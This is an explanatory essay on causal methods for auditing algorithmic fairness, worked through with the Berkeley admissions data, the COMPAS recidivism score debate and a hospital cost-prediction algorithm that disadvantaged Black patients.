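Suppose the university had trained a model on the six departments' records, using only sex and department as inputs. The best score for each applicant would be the past admission rate for their sex in their department. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would admit everyone who applied to department A or B and nobody else. Its decisions would match 71 per cent of the committees' decisions, compared with 61 per cent for a rule that rejected everyone.

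This rule admits 51 per cent of the men and 7 per cent of the women, which widens the gap from 14 points to 44. Yet sex has no direct effect on its decisions, since men and women who apply to the same department get the same result. The rule is unrealistic because it closes four departments to new students, but a single campus-wide cut-off pushes admissions in the same direction whenever some departments have more room than others.

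If the file left out the department, the model would have the opposite fault. It would use sex as a proxy for department, scoring every man 0.45 and every woman 0.30. A threshold of 0.4 would then admit all the men and none of the women. Software trained on the committees' records would discriminate directly by sex, even if no committee had.

### Holding the choice of department fixed

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, asks on a slide hosted by UCLA why an analyst should break the figures down by department rather than by some other variable. The reason has to come from a causal graph. In the usual graph for Berkeley, sex influences the choice of department, and both influence admission. Whether the committees treated men and women differently is a question about the direct effect of sex on admission, so answering it requires holding the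 department fixed.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this idea in Pearl's work. In one, every woman still applies to the department she preferred but puts "male" on the form. If no hidden cause links the variables, the direct-effect formula from the first section gives the result. Here it averages the differences between men's and women's admission rates in each department, weighted by the share of women who applied there. For the six departments, the average is about zero. If the committees had treated the women as they treated men, they would still have admitted 30 per cent of them. The whole 14-point gap therefore comes from the choice of department.

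This direct effect weights each department's difference between the sexes by the share of women's applications it received. If we weight the same differences by where men applied, women are 7 points ahead, mainly because 31 per cent of the men applied to department A, which favoured women by 20 points. The zero is also an average in which department A offset departments C and E, which favoured men by 3 and 4 points and received more than half of the women's applications. Bhadane and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation. Pearl's other version avoids it by fixing the department as well as the sex, which gives a separate effect for each department.

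### Whether the path through department is acceptable

Bickel and colleagues traced the gap to earlier stages of education, which had "shunted" women towards more crowded and less well funded fields. They never claimed that women faced no bias. Mathematics was an important part of this. Departments that required more of it tended to be easier to enter, perhaps because fewer people had the preparation. In a sample of applicants to Berkeley for autumn 1972, Sells (1975), in *Sex and Discipline Differences in Professional Socialization*, found that 57 per cent of the men but only 8 per cent of the women had taken the full sequence of high-school mathematics.

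If schools alone had steered women away from mathematics, a graduate committee could reasonably deny responsibility. But the table would look the same if women had avoided a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly, or because its recruiting material plainly addressed men. The university could also have underfunded the departments that women preferred. Those departments would then have rejected most applicants of both sexes, and the direct effect would still have been zero. An analyst could easily miss this, because a graph whose variables describe individual applicants does not include the budget.

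In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) make the judgement an explicit part of the analysis. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow X → D matters at Berkeley. If it isn't, the path X → W → D also counts, and the 14-point gap is a case of unresolved discrimination.

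Under this definition, every path from the attribute counts against the decision until somebody justifies it. The definition is a causal counterpart of statistical parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalised odds when the true outcome is the only one. It ignores spurious effects because they don't begin at the attribute, so it would miss redlining where the district is a confounder.

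The label also affects how one would repair a model. Suppose the admissions file includes a rating of each applicant's reference letters. The rating depends on the department, which we accept, and also on sex, because referees describe men more warmly:

letters = aX + bW + other influences

A linear model with access to sex can subtract aX from the rating and keep the rest. Without that access, a model has no general way to do this, so Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure gives the letters a weight of zero, which also discards the legitimate influence of department on them. As in the hiring example, the model needs the protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence.

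### Why the joint distribution is not enough

Even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, an auditor can't in general check for unresolved discrimination from the records alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this using the two scenarios from Hardt and colleagues described in the first section, one with a driving record and the other with income.

Let the attribute X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the outcome Y be 1 (good) or −1 (bad). The noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first scenario, the attribute affects the outcome, and the outcome affects the driving record:

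P(Y = 1 given X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

record = Y + noise

best score: S = record + X

In the second, the attribute affects income, and income alone affects the outcome:

income = X + 1 + noise, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2X)); otherwise X − 1 + noise

P(Y = 1 given income) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × income))

best score: S = income

The attribute, score and outcome have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Among people with X = 1 in the first scenario, 88 per cent have a good outcome and scores centred on 2, while 12 per cent have a bad outcome and scores centred on 0. In the second, their incomes are the same mixture, with 88 per cent centred on 2 and 12 per cent centred on 0. The case of X = −1 works the same way, so each group's scores have the same distribution in both scenarios. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a good outcome in the first scenario, given the attribute and the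 score, is 1 / (1 + e^(−2S)), which is also the formula in the second.

Someone with X = 1 and a score of 0.5 has a 73 per cent chance of a good outcome in either scenario. If we change X to −1 in the formula for the score and leave everything else alone, the score falls to −1.5 in the first scenario, which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance, and stays at 0.5 in the second. If we accept income as a resolving variable, only the first score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

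Adding the features to the data doesn't help, because one can define "income" as record + X in the first scenario and "record" as income − X in the second, which makes those columns match as well.

The theorem states that, even when the resolving variables are specified, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the true label and the features can in general determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalised odds. This second predictor is the record alone in the first scenario and income − X in the second, so enforcing equalised odds can either remove the use of the attribute or introduce it.

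The proof needs only one pair of indistinguishable scenarios, so data could still settle other cases. The two graphs imply different independences, so they can share a distribution only if at least one of them violates a condition called faithfulness. Faithfulness requires that variables be independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because influences happen to cancel exactly. When it holds, the independences in the data narrow down the possible graphs and can sometimes reveal unresolved discrimination.

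Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact cancellation, though it seems unlikely, arises naturally when people design predictors. The first scenario supports this. An arrow runs from the attribute to the outcome, yet the two are independent among people with the same score. This independence is calibration, and it holds because the best score already contains everything the attribute could reveal about the outcome. An auditor who relies on faithfulness is therefore making an assumption that an accurate model is most likely to violate.

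Human decisions can break it too, though less plausibly. In an example adapted from Bhadane and colleagues, a university has two departments, one that mostly men apply to and one that mostly women apply to. A committee tosses a fair coin for each applicant and reverses the result if the applicant chose the department more typical of the other sex. Everyone has a 50 per cent chance of admission, so admission is independent of sex within each department. Yet changing any applicant's sex, while keeping the department and coin toss the same, would reverse the decision.

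### An unmeasured cause of both choice and admission

The statistician William Kruskal raised a more practical objection with Bickel soon after the study appeared. Comparing men and women within a department can mislead if something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another.

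Suppose 100 men apply to an engineering department, half of them with strong mathematics. The department admits 60 per cent of the strong men and 20 per cent of the weak ones, or 40 men in total. Women with weak mathematics don't apply, so all 40 female applicants are strong, and the department admits 16 of them. Both sexes have an admission rate of 40 per cent, so Bickel's method would detect no bias, even though equally prepared men had a 60 per cent chance of admission.

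Splitting the data by department can make mathematical preparation differ between men and women, even if it was equally common among all applicants. Department choice depends on both sex and preparation, so the two become correlated among people who chose the same department. The resulting bias can also make a fair department appear to favour women. Bickel and colleagues had assumed that male and female applicants in a given field were equally qualified, and they acknowledged "enormous practical difficulties" in testing this.

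If the unmeasured trait could be anything at all, the records reveal very little. Bhadane and colleagues give limits for the effect of sex on admission to a particular department. Of all the women in the six-department data, 4.9 per cent applied to department A and got in, while 11.6 per cent of all the men applied there and were unsuccessful. The lower limit is the sum of these shares minus one:

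0.049 + 0.116 − 1 = −0.84

A similar calculation gives an upper limit of 0.80. Being a woman could therefore have lowered the chance of admission to department A by as much as 84 percentage points or raised it by as much as 80. The range is wide because most people applied to other departments, and nobody knows whether department A would have admitted them.

Bhadane and colleagues also test whether the data are compatible with sex having no direct effect on admission. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants and the share of all female applicants who applied there and were admitted, and keep the larger share. They do the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then add the two numbers. If any department's total exceeds 1, and the rest of the graph is right, sex must have had a direct effect. The Berkeley data passed this test in all of a million simulated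 draws. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" here, because passing is compatible with both discrimination and its absence.

The test could not have detected discrimination in these data. Only 12 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women applied to department C, so even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its total would have been 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. No other department could have come closer to 1. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the committees were fair. Still, a hidden trait would need an extraordinarily strong influence to conceal an effect of 80 points, and an analyst willing to limit its strength could narrow the range considerably. The original conclusion is still plausible, but it depends on an assumption about applicants' qualifications that no one can test using the admissions records.

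### What current software automates

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a program that computes the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects from a dataset and passes the numbers to a language model, which writes a report. Doing the calculations outside the language model seems sensible, because when Berarducci and colleagues gave a language model the raw records of 395 students instead, it miscalculated the total effect and drew a wrong conclusion about the mediator.

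The user still has to name the outcome, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind also assumes that no hidden causes link these groups of variables, so Kruskal's objection fully applies to it.

Two of Berarducci and colleagues' own examples show how much the result depends on the user's choice of confounders and mediators. Both use the same American census data to study the effect of sex on the probability of a low income. In the first, education is the confounder and working hours the mediator. The gap between women and men is 19 points, and the direct effect accounts for 16 of them. In the second, the confounders are family relationship and native country, and the mediators are hours and occupation. The gap is 17 points, but the total effect of sex is only half a point, and nearly all the rest is a spurious effect of family relationship. Berarducci and colleagues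 interpret the second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

That reading is hard to accept because the relationship column includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so it largely records the sex of married people. Almost no women are listed as husbands, so the program has hardly any data for comparing men and women in that large category. It fills such gaps by adding one imaginary record for every possible value. Treating family relationship as a confounder also assumes that sex does not influence it, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim's census analysis in the previous section made family status a mediator.

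The result for the Berkeley table depends just as much on how the user labels department. If she enters it as a mediator, the total effect of sex is the 14-point gap in men's favour, all of it indirect. If she enters it as a confounder, the total effect is 4 points in women's favour (43 per cent against 39). Mediator makes more sense, because an applicant's sex comes before her choice of department and probably influences it. But the program accepts either label, and the three columns of data fit both equally well.

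## The COMPAS risk score in criminal courts

In many American criminal courts, judges have a program's score for the defendant when they make a decision. The best known of these programs is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now called Equivant. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 using 137 items, none of which is race, from a questionnaire and criminal records.

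### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, draws on data from Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 11,757 people assessed at that stage in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. Its main comparison covers 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending.

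| Label and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

In the lending example a positive was a loan, but here it is a prediction of reoffending, which is bad for the defendant. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk label, was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label, was higher for white defendants, at 48 per cent compared with 28 per cent for Black defendants.

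Northpointe replied that the labels were about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants labelled higher-risk, 63 per cent of those who were Black and 59 per cent of those who were white were arrested again. This share is the positive predictive value, and predictive parity means that it is equal across groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was also well calibrated by race. In the same table, overall accuracy is 64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white defendants.

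Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the data file behind these numbers. ProPublica had removed people screened too late for a full two years of follow-up, but kept them if they had a new arrest. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 per cent to 45.1. False positive rates don't change, because they count only people without a new arrest, and false negative rates hardly change. With the error rates held fixed, the lower reoffending rate reduces the predictive value from 61 per cent to about 52 for defendants as a whole. The mistake therefore affects predictive value, Northpointe's preferred measure, more than the error rates ProPublica preferred.

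### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two sides' findings. In a group of n people, the base rate p is the share who will have a new arrest. PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The group contains np people who will have a new arrest, and the label catches np × (1 − FNR) of them.
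2. A share PPV of the higher-risk labels are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one.
3. The number of wrong labels is therefore np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing by n(1 − p), the number of people who will have no new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that the label has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Then:

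First group: FPR = 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 43%

Second group: FPR = 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 29%

The label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but non-reoffenders in the first group are 50 per cent more likely to receive it than those in the second. In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so predictive parity made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

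The identity doesn't determine which error rate must differ. In the example, a designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29 per cent and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the label would then miss 57 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the imbalance either. Chouldechova found a large one even at the higher cut-off suggested by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low. In concurrent work, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for whole scores. If a score is calibrated, the two groups' reoffenders can't have the same average score while their non-reoffenders also do, unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

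Chouldechova also worked out how the imbalance could affect penalties. If a higher-risk label always adds the same penalty, then among people with no new arrest, the average penalties of two groups differ by that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the label added 100 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend on average 21 more days there than white defendants with no new arrest.

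The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the two sides were addressing different questions rather than offering rival definitions of fairness. In her view, predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, whereas fairness concerns what the judge should do. Unequal error rates bear on the second question because they suggest that something has gone wrong, such as biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, but Hellman does not regard them as unfair in themselves.

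However, differences in error rates can suggest discrimination where there is none. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5 per cent. Screening everyone above that threshold misses 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes, because fewer Asian patients have low estimated risks. To equalise the two rates, doctors would have to screen white patients above 0.9 per cent and Asian patients above 2.5 per cent, and so skip Asian patients who would benefit. A court that equalised error rates in the same way would detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with higher estimated risks.

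Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Younger people reoffend more often, and the Black defendants in such data are younger on average. Because an age-only model fails ProPublica's test, the test can't show whether race, or anything that follows from it, influenced the score.

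### The effect of race, path by path

ProPublica did look for such an influence by fitting a regression to the labels. It found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later reoffending. The last adjustment is odd, since a later arrest can't have influenced an earlier score. Including it confuses how the label depends on race with how well the label predicts reoffending.

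*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, by Plečko and Bareinboim, compares white and non-white defendants more systematically. It applies the standard fairness model, with age and sex as confounders and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the current charge as mediators. It decomposes the gap between the two groups twice, once for recorded reoffending and once for Northpointe's predictions. The figures below are in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals. Indirect and spurious effects have their signs reversed, so a positive number always means a higher rate for non-white defendants.

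| Path | Effect on recorded reoffending | Effect on Northpointe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (± 2.6) | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect, through record and charge | 5.1 (± 1.2) | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 (± 1.5) | 3.8 (± 1.6) |
| Whole gap | 8.2 | 17.5 |

The first row shows that among defendants alike in age, sex, criminal record and charge, race makes no measurable difference to reoffending but does affect the prediction.

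Analysts can compute the direct-effect formula from the first section by using a fitted model to predict each defendant's label twice, once with race set to non-white and once with race set to white. They then average the differences, giving more weight to defendants whose age, sex and record are more common among white defendants than among defendants in general. This weighting makes the result an effect for white defendants.

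A small invented case shows the weights at work. Of 100 white defendants, 70 have a short record and 30 a long one. Of 100 non-white defendants, 50 have each. Suppose that switching race from white to non-white adds 4 points to the predicted risk with a short record and 10 with a long one. Short records make up 60 per cent of the whole sample but 70 per cent of the white group, so they get a weight of 0.7/0.6. Long records get 0.3/0.4. The direct effect is:

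0.6 × (0.7/0.6) × 4 + 0.4 × (0.3/0.4) × 10 = 2.8 + 3.0 = 5.8

Applying the white defendants' own shares, 70 and 30 per cent, to the two differences gives the same answer, but using weights also shows each person's contribution. When Plečko and Bareinboim repeated the decomposition in *Mind the Gap*, they again found a direct effect on the score and none on reoffending. The individual contributions showed that a small minority of defendants accounted for the effect on the score.

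They propose to settle the dispute between parity criteria by having a court rule on each path. Under the standard from the first section, predictions must show no effect along a forbidden path and the same effect as real outcomes along a permitted one. They imagine a court that permits differences arising from age and sex but forbids any direct effect and any effect through criminal record. Northpointe's predictions violate both prohibitions but pass on the permitted path, where the two effects, 3.8 and 3.2 points, are not significantly different.

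Race has no measurable direct effect on reoffending, so its direct effect on the prediction should be about zero whether the court forbids or permits the direct path. The court's choice matters only for the other two paths, where it determines whether the acceptable gap is zero, 8 points or something in between. The actual gap of 17.5 points is too large under any ruling, although some of the excess probably comes from splitting the score into two labels, which can widen a gap, as it did in the hiring model.

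The mathematical trade-off remains, however. Plečko and Bareinboim built new predictors for four possible rulings. Forbidding every path gave the smallest gap between the groups and the largest departure from predictive parity. Permitting the indirect and spurious paths gave the largest gap and the smallest departure, and also predicted better. They acknowledge that their imagined ruling was arbitrary. Still, a judge is better placed to decide whether prior offences justify a higher score than to choose between two conditional probabilities.

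### A direct effect in a score that has no entry for race

COMPAS does not take race as an input, so rerunning the program for a defendant of another race with the same answers would produce the same score. The 6 points in the decomposition are therefore a direct effect only relative to the mediators in the public data. They include every route from race to the score that does not pass through recorded offences or the current charge.

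Many such routes could exist. Rudin and colleagues tried to rebuild the score from Northpointe's documentation and checked which questionnaire items the public data contain. The general score uses 26 items in three groups, plus the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The public data include all 4 items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One of the missing questions asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above minimum wage.

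Suppose that the program adds 20 points to the predicted risk of anyone who reports trouble finding work. Among defendants alike in age, sex and record, 60 per cent of the non-white ones and 30 per cent of the white ones report such trouble. Their average predictions then differ by:

20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6 points

An analyst without the employment answers would attribute all 6 points to a direct effect of race. If employers' discrimination explains the difference in job trouble, the 6 points are an indirect effect. If something that merely accompanies race explains it, such as the local economy, they are a spurious effect. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions clearly violate the doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. That doesn't follow, because a questionnaire that treats everyone alike could produce the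 same number. Disparate impact would be the more natural complaint, and Northpointe could then try to justify the questions.

But the missing questions don't fully explain the result. If trouble finding work made people reoffend, and was more common among non-white defendants with a given record, the analysis of reoffending should also have shown a direct effect, but it found none. Whatever accounts for the 6 points raised non-white defendants' predictions without a matching rise in recorded reoffending, at least within the margin of error. That is a reason to examine the questions on work, education and drugs, but only Northpointe and the courts have defendants' answers.

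A score can have this fault and still be well calibrated for both groups if an opposite error offsets it. When a predicted probability is calibrated in every group, each group's average prediction equals its base rate, so the gap in predictions equals the gap in outcomes. If the effect along one causal path is too large, the effect along another must therefore be too small. *Mind the Gap* reports this pattern in the COMPAS score before anyone applies a threshold, with a direct effect that is too large and an effect through criminal record that is smaller than the corresponding effect on reoffending. These errors may hurt a Black defendant with a short record and help one with a long record.

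Rudin and colleagues' second objection concerns the treatment of age. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls linearly with age. To test this, they reasoned that every input except the two age terms can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to somebody with no other risk factor, and these minimum scores should show the effect of age alone. They found that the effect is not linear, because each extra year lowers the general raw score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

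"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" says that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. This is not quite accurate, because the published version uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The bands have a similar weakness, though. The paper's curve of score against age puts an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old a third of a point apart, but they are in the same band. If Black defendants tend to be younger within each band, the regression will attribute part of the effect of age to race. The objection has less force against Plečko and Bareinboim, whose formula does not require a straight line or bands. The curve is also a conjecture. It is based on about 100 people and assumes that somebody at nearly every age has the lowest possible answers to questions that nobody outside Northpointe can see.

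### Arrest as a record of crime

All of these analyses measure reoffending by new arrests, which depend both on what a person does and on whether the police notice and act.

The two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 could have reoffended at the same rate. If 60 per cent of each group reoffended, but police arrested five in six reoffenders in the first group and two in three in the second, the recorded base rates would be 50 and 40 per cent. A label with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 would then have false positive rates of 43 and 29 per cent, as before. Many of the false positives may also be people who reoffended but were not arrested, since such people make up a fifth of the recorded non-reoffenders in the first group and a third in the second.

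The lack of a measured direct effect of race on reoffending also becomes harder to interpret. If police are quicker to arrest non-white people for the same conduct, race directly raises the chance of a new arrest. A measured effect of zero would then mean that non-white defendants actually reoffend less than white defendants with the same record, and the 6-point excess in the predictions would understate the problem.

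Medical researchers can sometimes check a doubtful label against a better one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, then compared its estimates with a label that included blood tests given to the whole sample. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most of all among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have received a diagnosis. Courts have no equivalent test for checking their labels. They also do not learn what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem discussed under the New York bail case.

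### An audit checked against the parity gap

Researchers still use the COMPAS data to show that new audits work. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) presents a method that replaces the protected attributes in a person's file with those of the advantaged group, reruns the model, and records how much the score changes. He first trained his own logistic regression on the COMPAS data with race as an input, so he audited that model, not Northpointe's.

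Changing Black defendants' recorded race showed that it had worsened their risk scores by an average of 1.21 points. The shift for white defendants was zero by construction. Barach reports that these results are consistent with the model's statistical parity gap of 27 percentage points, and treats such agreement as evidence that the method is faithful.

The shift and the parity gap have the same sign but little else in common. The shift estimates the direct effect of recorded race on this model's score, while the parity gap also includes any difference that comes through age and prior offences. In Barach's other results, the model gave a favourable decision to about 49 per cent of Black defendants and 77 per cent of white defendants. Correcting every decision that depended on recorded race would raise the figure for Black defendants to about 54 per cent, narrowing the gap by about 4 points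 to 23.

An accurate measure of a direct effect shouldn't have to match the parity gap. The model trained on Berkeley's admissions records had a gap of 44 points but no direct effect of sex. Barach's method would correctly have given a shift of zero for that model, and so would have failed its own check. A better check would be to build a model with a known direct effect and test whether the audit recovers it.

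Barach acknowledges that the method uses no causal model of the world and that its results are not claims about real-world causation. Within those limits the test is sound, and it answers a precise question about a model that takes race as an input. The real COMPAS has no entry for race, so the test would have nothing to change.

### Sex as an input: State v. Loomis

A version of COMPAS used in Wisconsin did take sex into account. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his prison sentence to the state's supreme court, partly because the trial judge had seen a risk assessment that considered his sex. The court rejected the appeal, reasoning that using sex made the assessment more accurate, which served both defendants and the courts and was not a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. Loomis argued that his right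 to due process had been violated, so the court did not decide whether using sex violated equal protection, the usual constitutional objection to classifications by sex.

The figures strongly support the argument from accuracy for taking sex into account. Broward County did not use the separate test for women that Northpointe offered. ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of high-risk women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of high-risk men. About 19 per cent of the defendants were women. If they made up the same share of the high-risk group, that group's overall rate would be about 59 per cent, which overstates the women's risk by 11 points and understates the men's by less than 3. A judge who relied on the overall rate to detain anyone more likely than not to reoffend would therefore mistakenly detain high-risk women, who as a group are below that threshold. Chohlas-Wood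 and colleagues describe the same pattern in sex-blind risk tools generally, and note that including sex in the model usually corrects it.

The hiring model was repaired by fitting it with sex as an input and then averaging over sex. That method would not help here, because it would give men and women with the same record the same score and would still overestimate women's risk. The repair removed the managers' prejudice from the hiring model, but in the courts the difference between the sexes is at least partly a difference in conduct.

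Opponents of adding sex to the score can reply that a sentence should depend on what a person has done, and that no man chose to belong to a group with a higher reoffending rate. Adding sex deliberately creates a direct effect, so a man gets a higher score than a woman with an identical file because of how other men behave. Whether that is worse than overstating women's risk depends on whether one judges a decision by its rule or its results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues regard both positions as defensible but want people who favour blind scores to acknowledge who is harmed by them.

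The reasoning in Loomis for including sex in the score could also be used to justify including race. ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category, so adding race would probably improve the score's calibration too, by raising Black defendants' scores. Few people who accept the reasoning in Loomis would accept that. American courts scrutinise racial classifications more strictly than classifications by sex, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that using race can reinforce beliefs in inherent differences between groups. If policing explains part of the difference in recorded reoffending, calibrating the score to arrests by race would also lead to longer detention for groups that are policed more heavily.

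Hellman defends a more limited use of race, in which a program uses it to decide which other facts to count but not to add points directly. For instance, if housing instability predicted reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, the program would count it only for white defendants. Hellman argues that this design need not be disparate treatment in law. A causal audit would still detect a direct effect, because changing a defendant's race could change the score.

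Hellman's main reason is that better accuracy would shrink the disparity that ProPublica found, and Chouldechova's identity supports this. If the PPV in the earlier example rose from 0.6 to 0.9 with the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would fall from 43 and 29 per cent to 7 and 5 per cent. But nobody has shown that using protected attributes could improve accuracy that much. COMPAS ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants correctly only 64 per cent of the time, and in the New York pretrial data, adding race barely improved the predictions.

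## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost accurately

Hospitals are better placed than courts to check their labels, because they hold diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need them. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if the algorithm scored them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

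The data cover 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each year's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developer deliberately left out race.

### Equal costs, unequal health

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, they were $5,147 and $4,995.

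But Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

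A check of statistical parity would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off, so about 4.5 per cent of Black patients qualified, compared with 2.8 per cent of white patients. This apparent advantage disappears once one takes into account that Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2.

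### The path through access to care

Race can affect spending, the label Y, along two paths:

X → illness → Y

X → access to care and treatment → Y

The first path raises Black patients' costs because they are sicker, while the second lowers them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, and among those with the same specific conditions it cost $1,144 less. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

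Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortfall in spending. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Trust may also matter, since in a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care. Some of the shortfall could also be a spurious effect, if poverty is correlated with race but not caused by it.

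The two paths partly cancel. Black patients' average costs were $902 higher overall, so, very roughly, greater illness added $2,700 and poorer access subtracted $1,800. An analyst who measured only the total indirect effect of race would find a small effect in Black patients' favour.

Better prediction would not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $4,000 on Black patients, who find it harder to get appointments. It enrols anyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000. A white patient then needs four conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs five, even if every prediction is exactly right. The score reflects unequal access because the costs it predicts do, just as the hiring model reproduced the managers' preferences. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping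 for B*, describe bias from mismeasured labels as distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

| Assessment | Result | Reveals the problem? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cost | Good by the usual measures | No | Later spending |
| Calibration on cost | Nearly equal for both groups | No | Later spending and race |
| Calibration on health | 4.8 and 3.8 conditions at the cut-off | Yes | Diagnoses or test results, and race |
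| Direct effect of race | Zero, because race is not an input | No | The list of inputs |
| Indirect effect of race, both paths together | Probably small, raising Black patients' scores | No | Race, confounders and a causal graph |
| Indirect effect of race through access | Lowers the scores of equally ill Black patients | Yes | All of these, plus measures of health |

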